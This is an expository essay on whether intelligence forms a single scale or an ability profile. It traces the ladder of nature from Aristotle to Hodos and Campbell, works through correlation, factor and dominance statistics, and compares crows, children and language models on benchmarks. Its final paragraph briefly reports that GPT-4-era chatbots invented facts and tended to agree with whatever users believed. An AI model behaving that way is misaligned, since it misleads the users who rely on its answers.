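# One scale of intelligence or many: the scala naturae, general intelligence and ability profiles

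## What a single scale and an ability profile each claim

General intelligence is the idea that a single quality underlies, or at least summarizes, success at many different mental tasks. People rely on it when they call a chimpanzee smarter than a dog or ask whether a new AI system is smarter than a person. Such comparisons place every *agent* (anything researchers can test on tasks, such as a person, an animal or an AI system) on one scale of intelligence. Evolutionary biologists gave up an older form of this idea, a ladder of nature with humans above the other animals. But psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have since reported similar patterns among animals and among AI models. The main alternative to the single scale is the *ability profile*, which keeps an agent's scores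 on several abilities separate instead of combining them into one number.

### A crow, a child and a language model

New Caledonian crows make tools in the wild. In 2002, a captive one named Betty bent a straight piece of garden wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Psychologists later gave children the same problem with a pipe cleaner. Almost all three- and four-year-olds fail it, according to *Individual differences in children's innovative problem-solving are not predicted by divergent thinking* (Beck, Williams and colleagues, 2016). Yet they seem to understand what the task requires. Four-year-olds choose a ready-made hook over a straight pipe cleaner, and children who watch an adult make a hook quickly make their own.

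Another puzzle produced the opposite result. In *Of babies and birds*, Taylor, Cheke and colleagues (2014) gave crows and two-year-olds a clear box that released a reward when a block fell onto a platform inside it. The crows and children each first knocked the block onto the platform by accident, while pulling at something attached to it, and saw the reward drop out. Then the experimenters left the block outside the box. Sixteen of 22 children picked it up and put it through the right hole. None of the five crows did so in 100 trials each, and by the end they had stopped touching the block.

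Betty may have made her hook by following a routine of her species rather than by inventing something. *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) reports that 10 of 18 wild-caught crows bent their stick tools while making them. *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* provides better evidence of improvisation. The experimenters gave eight birds pieces too short to reach some food, and four of the birds joined pieces into a working tool without training.

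Language models are a stranger case, because by late 2026 they were helping to settle open problems in mathematics but could still fail easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that several of them gave the wrong number when asked how many mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them. Such mistakes are now uncommon for the best models. The top five got 96 to 98% of these easy questions right on a single try, though only 85.8% on average when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants. The gap between models and children was plainer in January, when *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave models basic visual puzzles, such as following one line through a tangle. The best model scored 49.7%, against 94.1% for adults, and also did worse than six-year-olds.

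### Three claims

Someone who looks at these three agents and still holds that intelligence is one thing may have any of three claims in mind.

The *ranking claim* is that, of any two agents, either one is more intelligent than the other or they are equally intelligent. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call something close to this the linear model of intelligence, and reject it. Anyone can rank agents by a formula that gives a weight to each kind of task, but they object that the formula is arbitrary, because another researcher can pick weights that are about as plausible and get a very different result. So the ranking claim is worth arguing over only if the order does not depend on the choice of weights. The order would not depend on it if one agent were at least as good as the other at everything, but the crow, the child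 and the model are not related in that way.

The more modest *summary claim* holds that an *aggregate score*, one number computed from many test scores, can be used to predict reasonably well how an agent will do on the separate tests and on tasks outside them. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) accepts this for people and IQ scores but calls it highly debatable for AI. A developer can get a high score by training a system on each subtest separately, and the total then predicts little about anything else. A person can accept the summary claim and still think of intelligence as many things. For example, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats a human's overall score as a sign of adequacy across reasoning, memory, perception and other faculties, rather than as the amount of a single trait.

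The *causal claim* is that one capacity inside the agent contributes to its performance on all the tasks, so an agent with more of it would do better at all of them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates this from the summary claim by distinguishing two senses of *g*, the general factor in human test scores. Psychometric *g* is a statistical regularity, while psychological *g* is a capacity that would explain the regularity and may or may not exist.

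Each of these claims can be true when the others are false, though they are easy to confuse. For example, a total score can be a useful summary without having a single cause. Krakauer lists several theories of this kind. On Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory, each test draws on many small processes, and scores on two tests correlate because the tests happen to share some of those processes. On the mutualism theory, separate abilities help one another to grow. On both theories, the total score predicts well, but nothing in the head corresponds to it.

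The reverse is possible too. Suppose a company sells one language model in twenty versions, each with different tools. The same underlying network contributes to every task, so the causal claim holds. But because the network is identical in all twenty versions, the differences in their scores come entirely from the tools. An average over all tasks might be a nearly useless guide to what a given version can do.

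A single score can also summarize abilities badly even when the ranking is undisputed. For example, three agents might score 10, 11 and 90 on memory and 10, 80 and 81 on arithmetic. Each agent does better than the one before on both tests, but the middle agent's total of 91 doesn't show that it is bad at memory and good at arithmetic.

A single cause of intelligence need not give a general ranking, because a causal claim is always about some class of agents. If every agent had some amount of one capacity, agents would at least be ranked by how much they had. But the claim might be true only of humans, whose brains are much alike, and crows and language models might have no shared capacity to compare. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, argue that skills which cluster in people need not cluster in other species. For instance, domestic animals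 follow a human's pointing finger to hidden food, but apes mostly do not unless they have lived closely with people.

### Variance, correlation and the first factor

The summary claim is the one that statistics can make exact, and the calculations are simple enough to do by hand. Here are invented scores for four children on a vocabulary test and a puzzle test, with each score's distance from the average.

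| Child | Vocabulary | Distance from average | Puzzles | Distance from average | Product of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | −3 | 10 | −15 | 45 |
| Ben | 4 | −1 | 30 | +5 | −5 |
| Cal | 6 | +1 | 20 | −5 | −5 |
| Dee | 8 | +3 | 40 | +15 | 45 |

*Variance* measures how much the scores on a test differ: square the distances and average the squares. It is 5 for vocabulary and 125 for puzzles. *Correlation* measures how far two tests rise and fall together. The products in the last column are positive when a child is on the same side of the average on both tests, and they average 20. Dividing by the spread of each test removes the units:

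$$r = \frac{20}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{125}} = 0.8$$

A correlation between two tests lies between −1 and 1. At 1, the scores fall exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against each other. At 0, they have no straight-line relationship, though they may be related in another way. Below 0, high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other.

If everybody scores the same on a test, the scores have no variance and cannot be correlated with anything. An ability that all the agents have in full therefore cannot show up in a correlational analysis, however important it is. In *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the same six tasks as 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 to find out whether the same questions were hard for both. They could not compute the correlation for two models on the mathematics task, because those models had answered every question correctly.

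Now for the single number. First put both tests on a common footing by dividing each distance by the square root of the test's variance, so that every test has variance 1. Write $z_{ij}$ for agent $i$'s result on test $j$ in these units. A weighted sum over $K$ tests is

$$s_i = w_1 z_{i1} + w_2 z_{i2} + \dots + w_K z_{iK}$$

The *first principal component* is the weighted sum with the largest possible variance, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. (Without that limit, one could increase the variance just by using larger weights.) With two tests, the variance of $s$ is $1 + 2r w_1 w_2$. For a positive $r$, this is largest when the weights are equal, and then it is $1 + r$. The two tests have a total variance of 2, so for the four children the first component accounts for 1.8 out of 2, or 90% of the variation.

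The 90% figure has two limits. First, it means little without the number of tests. Two uncorrelated tests would still give 50%, since one component out of two must capture at least half the variation. With $K$ tests that all correlate at $r$, the share is $(1 + (K-1)r)/K$, so ten unrelated tests give 10% and ten tests correlating at 0.4 give 46%. Second, the component gives Ben and Cal the same score, exactly zero, even though Ben is better at puzzles and Cal knows more words.

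Factor analysis, a closely related method, sets aside the variance unique to each test and finds the dimension that best accounts for the rest. That dimension is called the *first factor*, or *general factor*, and researchers often use the first principal component as a substitute for it. Both methods produce a first dimension from almost any table of scores, so researchers have discovered something only if they also find that every test correlates positively with every other, or that the factor accounts for a much larger share of the variance than chance would produce.

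All of these quantities describe how the members of a group differ from one another. In one of their studies, Beck and colleagues found that children with better vocabulary scores were more likely to invent the hook. This finding describes differences among those children and does not show that bending a hook requires vocabulary. Betty bent one without having any vocabulary.

### Order and distance

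Subtracting one agent's score from another's is meaningful only if the scores record the size of the gaps between agents as well as their order. The finishing places in a race give only the order of the runners, while their times also give the gaps. If researchers know only the order of four AI systems, they may label them 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 2, 4, 8, and neither set of labels is more correct. The first set shows steady growth and the second shows doubling, although the underlying facts are the same. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that talk of intelligence growing exponentially presupposes an ordering of intelligences. It also presupposes that the gaps between them can be measured.

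To speak of distance, one needs a unit. The model that Tan and colleagues used to score children shows how one might get it. It places children and questions on the same scale, and makes the chance of a correct answer depend only on the gap between the child's ability $\theta$ and the question's difficulty $\delta$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{e^{\theta - \delta}}{1 + e^{\theta - \delta}}$$

A child whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% if the child's ability is one unit higher, 88% if it is two units higher, and 95% if it is three. Each unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on any question, so a unit of ability means the same thing all along the scale. Percentage points don't have this property, since the rises from 50% to 73% and from 88% to 95% both correspond to one unit of ability.

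But the unit depends on the assumption that questions have the same order of difficulty for everybody. This assumption fails quite badly for children and models. Tan and colleagues found that questions easy for children were only slightly more likely to be easy for models. Children did relatively better on addition and models on fractions. Flat shapes were easier than solid ones for children to rotate mentally, but harder for models. The distance between a child and a model on this scale would therefore depend on which questions were chosen.

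### What a profile assumes

AI test results make it easy to argue that researchers should report ability profiles rather than a single score. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, after removing those that models already answered reliably. GPT-6 Astra came first with 65.6% and Qwen-3.8-Max second with 63.9%, yet Qwen was better at reading text in images and at recognizing what the images show. The totals separate these two models from the weakest, which scored 24.0%, but they are a poor guide to which of the two a user should pick.

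A profile has the same problem as a single scale, because each of its entries is also an aggregate score. In the category that Su and colleagues call grounding, the same two models are nearly tied, at 31.7% and 31.1%. Within that category, Qwen led by 15 points on abstract concepts and trailed by almost 5 on counting. Counting makes up about four-fifths of the category; with equal weights, Qwen would lead by 43% to 38%. So anyone who offers a profile is also claiming that its list separates the right abilities and that each ability is unified enough to be summarized by one number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any definitive list of abilities exists.

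They still use the phrase "general intelligence" for breadth, meaning the ability to use information to reach a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. Krakauer notes that psychologists have used it for the correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. Either can exist without the other. Among programs that play only board games, the ones strong at chess might also be strong at Go, which would give a general factor among very narrow agents. An agent could also be broad while belonging to a group in which no two abilities correlate. If researchers measure abilities separately in agents as different as a crow, a child and a language model, does anything remain that deserves to be called general intelligence in either sense?

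## The ladder of nature and why biologists gave it up

The ladder of nature, or *scala naturae* in Latin, is the oldest single scale, and it has a rung for every being. It adds two ideas to the ranking claim. People took a being's rung to show its worth, and once ideas of evolution had spread, they often took the rungs to be stages through which life had climbed toward humans. Biologists now reject both ideas, but that alone doesn't refute the ranking claim.

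### From Aristotle to the chain of being

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle ranked animals by features he could observe. He placed animals with blood above those without it, and animals that bear live young above those that lay eggs. He saw no sharp breaks in the series, and described nature as "proceeding little by little from things lifeless to animal life" (quoted in Ragan, 2009, *Trees and networks before and after Darwin*).

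The historian Arthur Lovejoy, who wrote the standard account of the idea in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936), pointed out that Aristotle had more than one ranking. One ranked animals in eleven grades by how developed their young are at birth. Another ranked living things by the powers of the soul: plants can feed and grow, animals can also sense, and humans can also reason. In this second ranking, each kind of being has every power of the kinds below it and one more, so the order does not depend on how the powers are weighted. Real animals seldom line up so neatly, and Lovejoy noted that Aristotle knew a creature could be superior to another in one respect and inferior to it in a different one.

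Later thinkers were less careful. Lovejoy described the chain of being as a combination of three ideas: that every kind of thing that could exist does exist, that no gaps separate neighboring kinds, and that some kinds are more perfect than others. Medieval Christians put God at the top, followed by angels, humans, animals, plants and minerals. In 1304 the philosopher Ramon Llull described the order as a stairway of eight steps, with stones on the first and God on the last. *Before Linnaeus and Darwin* describes a similar ranking in China, where the sixteenth-century physician Li Shizhen arranged animals from insects through fish, reptiles, birds and beasts to humans, an order he called "from humble to noble".

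Ragan finds that naturalists had largely abandoned the chain by about 1780, well before Darwin, for several reasons. In 1721 Richard Bradley compared organisms part by part and found that a species could be more perfect in some parts and less perfect in others. He admitted that humans, judged by their bodies, belonged in the middle of his chapter on animals, but he moved them to the end out of respect. Coral polyps and the green *Hydra* looked partly like plants and partly like animals, so they had no obvious place in the chain. A chain also requires the most perfect plant to sit next to the least perfect animal, but Carl Linnaeus, the founder of modern classification, thought that nature joined imperfect plants to imperfect animals, which suggests two lines spreading from a common base. In 1766 Peter Simon Pallas proposed a branching tree.

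It is unclear whether Pallas meant a family tree. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck gave an evolutionary meaning to the trees he published in 1809 and 1815, but his theory still included something like a moving ladder, in which primitive life kept arising afresh and existing life changed into higher forms.

### Darwin's tree and the ladder of minds

Charles Darwin sketched a tree in a notebook in 1837 and printed one in *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Species split and their descendants go on changing separately, so every living species sits at the tip of its own branch rather than on a higher or lower rung. The ancestors of goldfish and people split more than 400 million years ago, and both lines have been evolving for the same length of time since.

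Leadbeater and Thornton (2025) point out in *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* that Darwin was less firm about this when he turned to minds. In *The Descent of Man*, he wrote that the difference between the human mind and the minds of the higher animals is "one of degree and not of kind". He needed some continuity between them because a human mind with no precursors would have been a serious problem for his theory. But the remark doesn't specify what differs in degree. Species would form a ladder if they had different amounts of one thing, intelligence, but not if they differed by various amounts in twenty separate abilities.

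Early comparative psychologists mostly took it in the first way. George Romanes, who inherited Darwin's notes on instinct, watched two rotifers (microscopic water animals) fight under his microscope and found it hard to believe that they lacked "some amount of intelligence". *Consciousness reduced* (Jarrett, 2020) recounts the episode from Romanes's *Animal Intelligence* (1882). Romanes also thought that the lower an animal was on the scale, the more its behavior consisted of reflexes and the less it could adjust to new conditions.

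Darwin and Romanes also placed human beings on the ladder of minds. Darwin put people with microcephaly, who have unusually small heads and brains, on a scale of arrested development between apes and other humans, and he linked them to the peoples whom Victorians called savages. Romanes visited asylums and ranked the inmates he called idiots from lower to higher. Jarrett argues that both men used such people as evidence because they seemed to fill the gap between animal and human minds. This was poor evidence, because neither a disabled person living in 1880 nor a living chimpanzee was a surviving stage of human evolution.

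Psychologists also used the scale in their methods. In 1894 Conwy Lloyd Morgan advised researchers not to explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if one lower on the psychological scale could explain it. Morgan's rule still helps researchers avoid wishful readings of animal behavior. But people and great apes both recognize themselves in mirrors, and a researcher who always prefers the lower faculty for the ape ends up with two mechanisms where one might explain the behavior in both species. As late as 1958, the psychologist Harry Harlow expected animals' success on learning problems, ranked by difficulty, to roughly match their positions on the "phylogenetic scale", a name taken from evolutionary biology, which had no such scale.

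### Hodos and Campbell's argument

William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked the idea of a ladder of nature in their 1969 paper "Scala naturae: Why there is no theory in comparative psychology". Their main targets included M. E. Bitterman's experiments comparing goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys. Macphail (1987) gives a careful account of their critique in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*.

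In serial reversal, one of Bitterman's two tasks, an animal learns which of two options brings food, and then the experimenter repeatedly switches which one does. Rats get better at adjusting to the switches, but Bitterman's goldfish did not. In the other task, probability learning, each option brings food on only some trials. Both tasks had a spatial version, with the options in different places, and a visual one. Bitterman classed each performance as "ratlike" or "fishlike". Rats and monkeys were ratlike in every version, pigeons in all but visual probability learning, turtles only in the spatial versions, and goldfish in none.

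The results lined up neatly, and Bitterman described what happens "as we ascend the phyletic scale". The summary of *The Evolution of Intelligence* (1965), his Scientific American article for a wider public, refers to animals on "various rungs of the evolutionary ladder". Oddly, he kept the idea of a ladder even though his main point was that animals' intelligence differs in kind, rather than in degree as Darwin had thought.

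Hodos and Campbell's objection can be set out as follows:

1. No living species in such a series is the ancestor of another.
2. So goldfish, turtle, pigeon, rat and monkey are not successive members of one lineage.
3. To find out how intelligence evolved, one must find out how it changed from ancestors to descendants.
4. So a trend across these five species does not show how intelligence evolved.

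The first premise is hard to dispute. A species can in principle survive alongside a daughter species that split off from it, but monkeys did not descend from goldfish.

In the evolutionary tree of the five species, the oldest fork separates goldfish from the other four. The next separates turtles and pigeons from rats and monkeys, and each of those pairs then splits. Swapping the two branches at any of these four forks doesn't change how the species are related, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 equally correct ways to write them in a row. One is goldfish, monkey, rat, turtle, pigeon. The familiar row, with the monkey at the end, is another, and the tree gives no reason to prefer it.

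The third premise needs more explanation, because biologists do learn about ancestors by comparing living species. Suppose that rats improve at reversals and goldfish don't. Either the rat's ancestors gained the skill after the two lines split, or the goldfish's ancestors lost it. Testing turtles, pigeons and monkeys as well doesn't settle the matter, since they are all on the rat's side of the oldest fork. A researcher would do better to test a shark, whose line branched off before that fork. If sharks have the skill, a loss in goldfish becomes more likely. So distant species can be informative about evolution when a researcher picks them for their places on the tree, but not when they merely form a row that ends near humans. (In this case the observation itself did not last: Bitterman later withdrew the claim that goldfish never improve.)

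Hodos and Campbell concluded that comparisons like Bitterman's "do not permit generalizations to be made about the evolution of intelligence". They also rejected the idea that evolution was heading toward humans, which they illustrated with the poet Emerson's lines about a worm "striving to be man". Marino (2003), in *Has Scala Naturae Thinking Come Between Neuropsychology and Comparative Neuroscience?*, quotes their reply that primates are "only one of the many lines of vertebrates" to have evolved and survived.

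Macphail thinks the critics were right but overlooked one of Bitterman's aims. Many psychologists then believed that all animals learn in basically the same way, which was one reason they studied little besides rats. Bitterman wanted to test that belief. A single clear difference between any two species would have refuted it, and very distant species were the obvious place to look. For this test, it did not matter that goldfish are not the ancestors of other living animals.

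### Grades, levels and anagenesis

Other psychologists defended the ladder in a revised form. Their main concept was the *grade*, a group of species at the same level of organization, whatever their descent. Birds and mammals, for example, evolved warm blood separately but belong to one grade in that respect. A *clade*, by contrast, is an ancestor and all its descendants. *Anagenesis* is advance within a lineage, such as a move from a lower grade to a higher one. Gilbert Gottlieb argued in 1984 that comparative psychology did have a theory, in that it classified adaptive behavior by grade, independently of descent.

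Campbell and Hodos replied in 1991 that evolutionary scientists could not agree on what anagenesis meant. They also cited a colleague's verdict that the anagenetic study of learning had failed. Learning leaves no fossils, so nobody can trace its advance along a lineage. They had already dismissed *integrative levels*, the related idea that nature is a series of levels of increasing organization, as essentially anagenesis.

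Greenberg (1995), in *Anagenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, replied that evolutionary scientists still used the concept and mostly meant progressive change by it. He identified progress with growing complexity and offered several ways of assigning grades. One compares brain size with body size. Another, by Gregory Razran, has eleven levels of learning, from getting used to a stimulus to thinking. Greenberg preferred T. C. Schneirla's scheme, which ranks animals by how flexible their behavior is. Schneirla and Ethel Tobach had divided this scale into five levels and put all primates on the highest. Greenberg proposed splitting that level into three, for primates without language, apes that had learned some language, and humans.

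The ranking depends heavily on who draws up the levels, as Greenberg's choice of language for the last step shows. If he had split the top level by memory for places or skill at moving through trees, humans might not have ranked highest. He conceded that classification is always somewhat arbitrary and that many orderly arrangements are possible, which means that no single arrangement is the ladder of nature.

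Complexity is a more objective candidate, since one can count the different types of parts an organism has. Greenberg quotes two theorists, Peter Saunders and Mae-Wan Ho, who thought that increasing complexity was a law of evolution in its own right. Even they claimed only "a practicable partial ordering of species", in which some pairs may have no rank relative to each other. The proposed law also has many exceptions. Tapeworms have lost the gut their ancestors had, and many cave animals have lost their eyes. Complex animals could also evolve without a drive toward complexity. Life began near the minimum complexity a living thing can have, so undirected change would in time produce a few very complex species while most organisms stayed simple.

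Greenberg's other defense was that comparing distant species is useful. He quotes Tobach's observation that testing the drug thalidomide on sea urchin eggs, rather than adult mammals, would have kept it off the market. This may be true, but it doesn't answer Hodos and Campbell, because we can learn that a drug is dangerous from sea urchin eggs without learning anything about the course of evolution.

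Macphail describes one way the defenders could have been right. Suppose some constraint forced intelligence to evolve in the same order in every lineage, adding one new device at a time, with each device depending on all the earlier ones. Then a species with more devices really would be more advanced, and a fish, a bird and a monkey could show successive steps even though none descended from another. This is Aristotle's ranking by powers of the soul, with a reason added for their order. Nobody in the debate showed that intelligence evolved like this. Without such evidence, Macphail thought, it was misleading to treat the intelligence of a less advanced species as a stage in the ancestry of a more advanced one.

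### Ladder language today

Few biologists would now defend the scala naturae, but many still write as if it existed. In 2013, two biologists at the University of Padua reported searching 67,413 articles published in 16 leading journals between 2005 and 2010. They looked for "lower" or "higher" in front of 14 words such as "plants", "vertebrates" and "primates", then read the sentences to remove false hits. They found such phrases in 1,287 articles, or 1.9%. The rate was higher in some of the journals one would expect to be most careful, at 6.1% in *Molecular Biology and Evolution* and 4.8% in the *Annual Review of Ecology, Evolution, and Systematics*.

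These figures measure wording, and the belief behind it may be more or less common than the wording. Botanists can use "higher plants", an old name for plants with internal vessels, without ranking anything. But the search could not find "primitive", "subhuman" or "highly evolved", which Marino lists as signs of the same thinking.

The ladder may survive in the study of animal minds, both in the words researchers use and in the questions they ask. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, observe that researchers routinely describe cognition as "higher" or "advanced", though hardly anyone writes of higher locomotion or sophisticated metabolism. Researchers call crows "feathered apes" but never ask whether humans are a kind of crow. Barton and Barrett argue that even a scientist who welcomes evidence of planning or reasoning in a crow has taken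 the list of abilities worth finding from human psychology.

Their paper belongs to a Royal Society journal issue on diverse animal minds, which Leadbeater and Thornton introduced in June 2025. Leadbeater and Thornton reject a linear scale with primates at the top and treat every living species as the endpoint of its own evolutionary path. They want to learn as much from species that do badly on primate-style tests as from those that do well. They also refuse to rank associative learning, in which an animal links events that occur together, at the bottom, because evolution can build very different minds by adjusting what an animal notices and how long it remembers.

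Barton and Barrett go further and doubt that researchers can separate cognition from an animal's senses and movements at all. In the primate brain, regions that process vision also take part in working memory and in handling numbers, so it is unclear where seeing stops and thinking starts. If they are right, a test that tries to remove the effects of eyes, hands or beaks to measure pure intelligence may have nothing left to measure. This would be a much more serious problem for a single scale than the shape of the tree is. But the argument depends on a disputed view of how minds work, and one can accept Darwin's account of descent without accepting that view.

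### The case of body mass

From heaviest to lightest, a blue whale, an elephant, a human, a pigeon and a mouse are in order of body mass. This order is correct even though none of these species is the ancestor of another, because mass is the same quantity in all of them and a kilogram is the same amount of it.

Animals can be ranked by mass whether or not evolution has a direction. Some of the elephants that colonized Mediterranean islands evolved into animals about a meter tall. They were lighter than their ancestors but no less evolved, and their mass could still be measured on the same scale.

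Hodos and Campbell's argument refutes less than it may seem to. If it succeeds, and I see no good reply to it, then no one can reconstruct the history of intelligence by lining up living species. Together with Darwin's tree, it also removes a common reason for believing in human supremacy, that evolution was heading toward humans. But a person could give up both ideas and still believe that humans are the most intelligent animals, just as blue whales are the heaviest. Being the most intelligent would not put humans at the top of nature, any more than being the heaviest puts whales there.

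Macphail accepted part of the ranking claim, writing that it is reasonable to call one species more intelligent than another if it can solve a wider range of problems, even if the two evolved along quite different paths. But when each species can solve problems that the other cannot, the ranking depends on which problems we count and how we weight them. Objects can be ranked by mass without such a choice, and the evolutionary tree cannot show whether the same is true of ranking species by intelligence.

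The tree does bear on the question indirectly, because lineages that have faced different problems for millions of years have no obvious reason to improve at everything together. *Heliconius* butterflies feed on pollen and have to remember routes between scattered plants. The brain structures they use for learning have grown greatly, and their long-term visual memory is better than that of related butterflies. Yet they are no better than those relatives at learning about smells, according to a study that Leadbeater and Thornton summarize. In 1971 the psychologist Robert Lockard concluded from cases of specialization that what people had called intelligence was a collection of special abilities, each evolved to meet a particular ecological problem.

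But some problems are common to every way of life. Macphail pointed out that causes precede effects in every environment, so an animal anywhere can gain by learning which events lead to which. One general capacity for learning might therefore be useful in every lineage, whatever special skills evolved alongside it. He argued that only experiments can settle whether species that live very differently share ways of solving problems.

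## When agents with different abilities can be ranked

Suppose that a crow finds hidden food faster than its sister, remembers more hiding places and makes better tools. It is more capable than its sister however we weigh these abilities, because it is better at all three. One agent *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. In most pairs, neither agent dominates the other, and the dispute over a single scale is mostly about those pairs.

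### Three agents and four abilities

Here are invented scores for three agents, with four ways of combining them.

| Agent | Memory | Arithmetic | Planning | Vision | Equal weights | Memory doubled | Arithmetic doubled | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

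B dominates C because it is equal at planning and better at everything else, so no choice of weights can put C ahead. A and B are *incomparable*, meaning neither dominates the other and they are not equal on everything. They tie with equal weights, but A wins if memory counts double and B wins if arithmetic counts double. The geometric mean (here, the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together) penalizes uneven scores, so A falls to about 2.5 while B stays at 3.

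The comparison between A and B depends on the units as well as the weights. If the scores record only who is better than whom, a researcher could just as well use their squares or square roots. With squares, A's average is 11.5 and B's is 9. With square roots, A's average is 1.66 and B's is 1.73. B dominates C in every version, because dominance depends only on the order of the agents on each ability. We can therefore say that B is better than C without choosing weights or a unit of ability.

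Some incomparable pairs are closer to having an order than others. A and C are incomparable too, because C is slightly better at arithmetic. But C gets the higher weighted average only if the weight on arithmetic is greater than the sum of the weights on planning and vision and three times the weight on memory. If someone picked the weights at random, with every way of dividing the total weight equally likely, C would beat A one time in 16, while B would beat A half the time.

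### The chance of dominance

How common is dominance? Pick two agents, X and Y, at random from the same population and compare them on $n$ abilities, ignoring ties. If the abilities are unrelated, X has a one-half chance of being better on each, and so a chance of $(1/2)^n$ of being better on all of them. Y has the same chance, so the probability that one of them dominates the other is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n = 2^{1-n}$$

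This is one pair in two for two abilities, one in eight for four, and one in 512 for ten.

But abilities are often related. Suppose that each one follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same spread, and that every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5. We can then treat each ability as the sum of a part that all the abilities share and a part of its own, with equal variances. The difference between X and Y on ability $i$ is

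$$X_i - Y_i = S + E_i$$

where $S$ is their difference on the shared part and $E_i$ is their difference on the separate part. X is better on ability $i$ when $S$ is greater than $-E_i$. So X is better on everything when $S$ is the largest of the $n+1$ numbers $S, -E_1, \dots, -E_n$. These are independent draws from the same bell curve around zero, and each of them is equally likely to be the largest. X therefore dominates with probability $1/(n+1)$, and the chance that either agent dominates is

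$$\frac{2}{n+1}$$

| Number of abilities | Unrelated | All correlating at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 2% |

The first principal component can hold most of the variance in a population's abilities even when most pairs of agents can't be ranked by dominance. If ten abilities all correlate at 0.5, the component holds 55% of the variance, by the formula given earlier, but in more than four out of five pairs each agent is better than the other at something. Even if the correlations were all 0.8 and the component held 82% of the variance, one agent would dominate the other in only about 46% of pairs.

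The total score would still be informative. In the population with correlations of 0.5, the agent with the higher total is better on about 77% of the individual abilities. So the summary claim can hold quite well even when we cannot rank most of the agents without choosing weights.

These figures are for two members of one population. Dominance is much more common between very unequal agents. If the average member of one group is three standard deviations above the average member of another on each of ten unrelated abilities, a random member of the stronger group dominates a random member of the weaker one about 84% of the time.

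The chance that one agent dominates another also depends on how finely the list divides abilities. If B has the better memory overall but C is better at remembering faces, neither dominates the other on a list that separates memory for faces from memory for places. Lengthening the list can end a case of dominance, but it can create one only between agents that were tied on every ability before.

### The argument of Chilson and Schwitzgebel

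The most developed recent argument against a single scale is that of Chilson and Schwitzgebel. It has roughly four premises:

1. An agent can have a lot of intelligence for one kind of goal and environment and little for another.
2. There is no privileged list of kinds of goals and environments.
3. There are no privileged weights for combining them.
4. Across different kinds of agents, success at one kind of task goes only weakly with success at others.

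They conclude that any single scale of intelligence is arbitrary and throws away a great deal of information.

To support the premise about lists, they point out that few environments suit human beings. Almost any human plan would fail in the deep sea, inside the Earth's crust or in interstellar space. People also can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. We would think a test of such tasks unfair, but there is as much reason to call our tests unfair to dolphins. It is not even clear whether to include vision. Finding the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing but seems to have little in common with solving word puzzles.

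The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam, in *What is intelligent life?* (2024), explain why our own list may seem more natural than it is. They think "intelligence" is a label for a jumble of separate traits that helped our ancestors survive. California ground squirrels chew discarded rattlesnake skin and rub it on their bodies, which hides their scent from the snakes, and people find this clever. People find it stupid when the same squirrel freezes in front of a car, but freezing also protects squirrels from their natural predators, which are sensitive to movement. On this view, our judgements depend on what surprises us and on what would be a good solution to a human problem.

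The premise about weights is closely connected to the one about lists, because in an equal-weight average, replacing "memory" with "memory for faces" and "memory for places" has the same effect as counting memory twice if an agent does equally well on both. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also consider more complicated formulas, in which a severe failure on an important task keeps the total low whatever else the agent can do. The geometric mean is a mild version of this, and it ranks B above A. They think such formulas just involve more choices. Another of their examples is the contrast between crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge and skill) and fluid intelligence (flexible reasoning about new problems), where it is not obvious how much knowledge makes up for a given weakness in reasoning.

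The argument depends heavily on its fourth premise. If every reasonable choice of list and weights ranked agents in the same order, it wouldn't matter that the choice was arbitrary, just as it doesn't matter that the choice between pounds and kilograms is. Chilson and Schwitzgebel state the premise carefully, saying that a linear scale loses information to the extent that the correlations between abilities are weak. Their evidence for weak correlations is better for animals than for people. For people they cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, but people's scores on different mental tests do correlate positively. Many animals, however, are very good at the few things their way of life requires and poor at most others.

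For AI, they build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term *savant system* in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) for an AI that greatly exceeds people in some respects and has significant deficits in others. The examples are chatbots of the GPT-4 period, which could write a ten-page paper in seconds and drew on much of the internet to answer a question, but also invented facts and tended to agree with whatever the user already believed. Schneider counts them as general intelligences because they combine information across many topics and respond flexibly to new situations. They were not what Schneider calls strict AGI (artificial general intelligence), which would match the cognitive abilities of a normal human.

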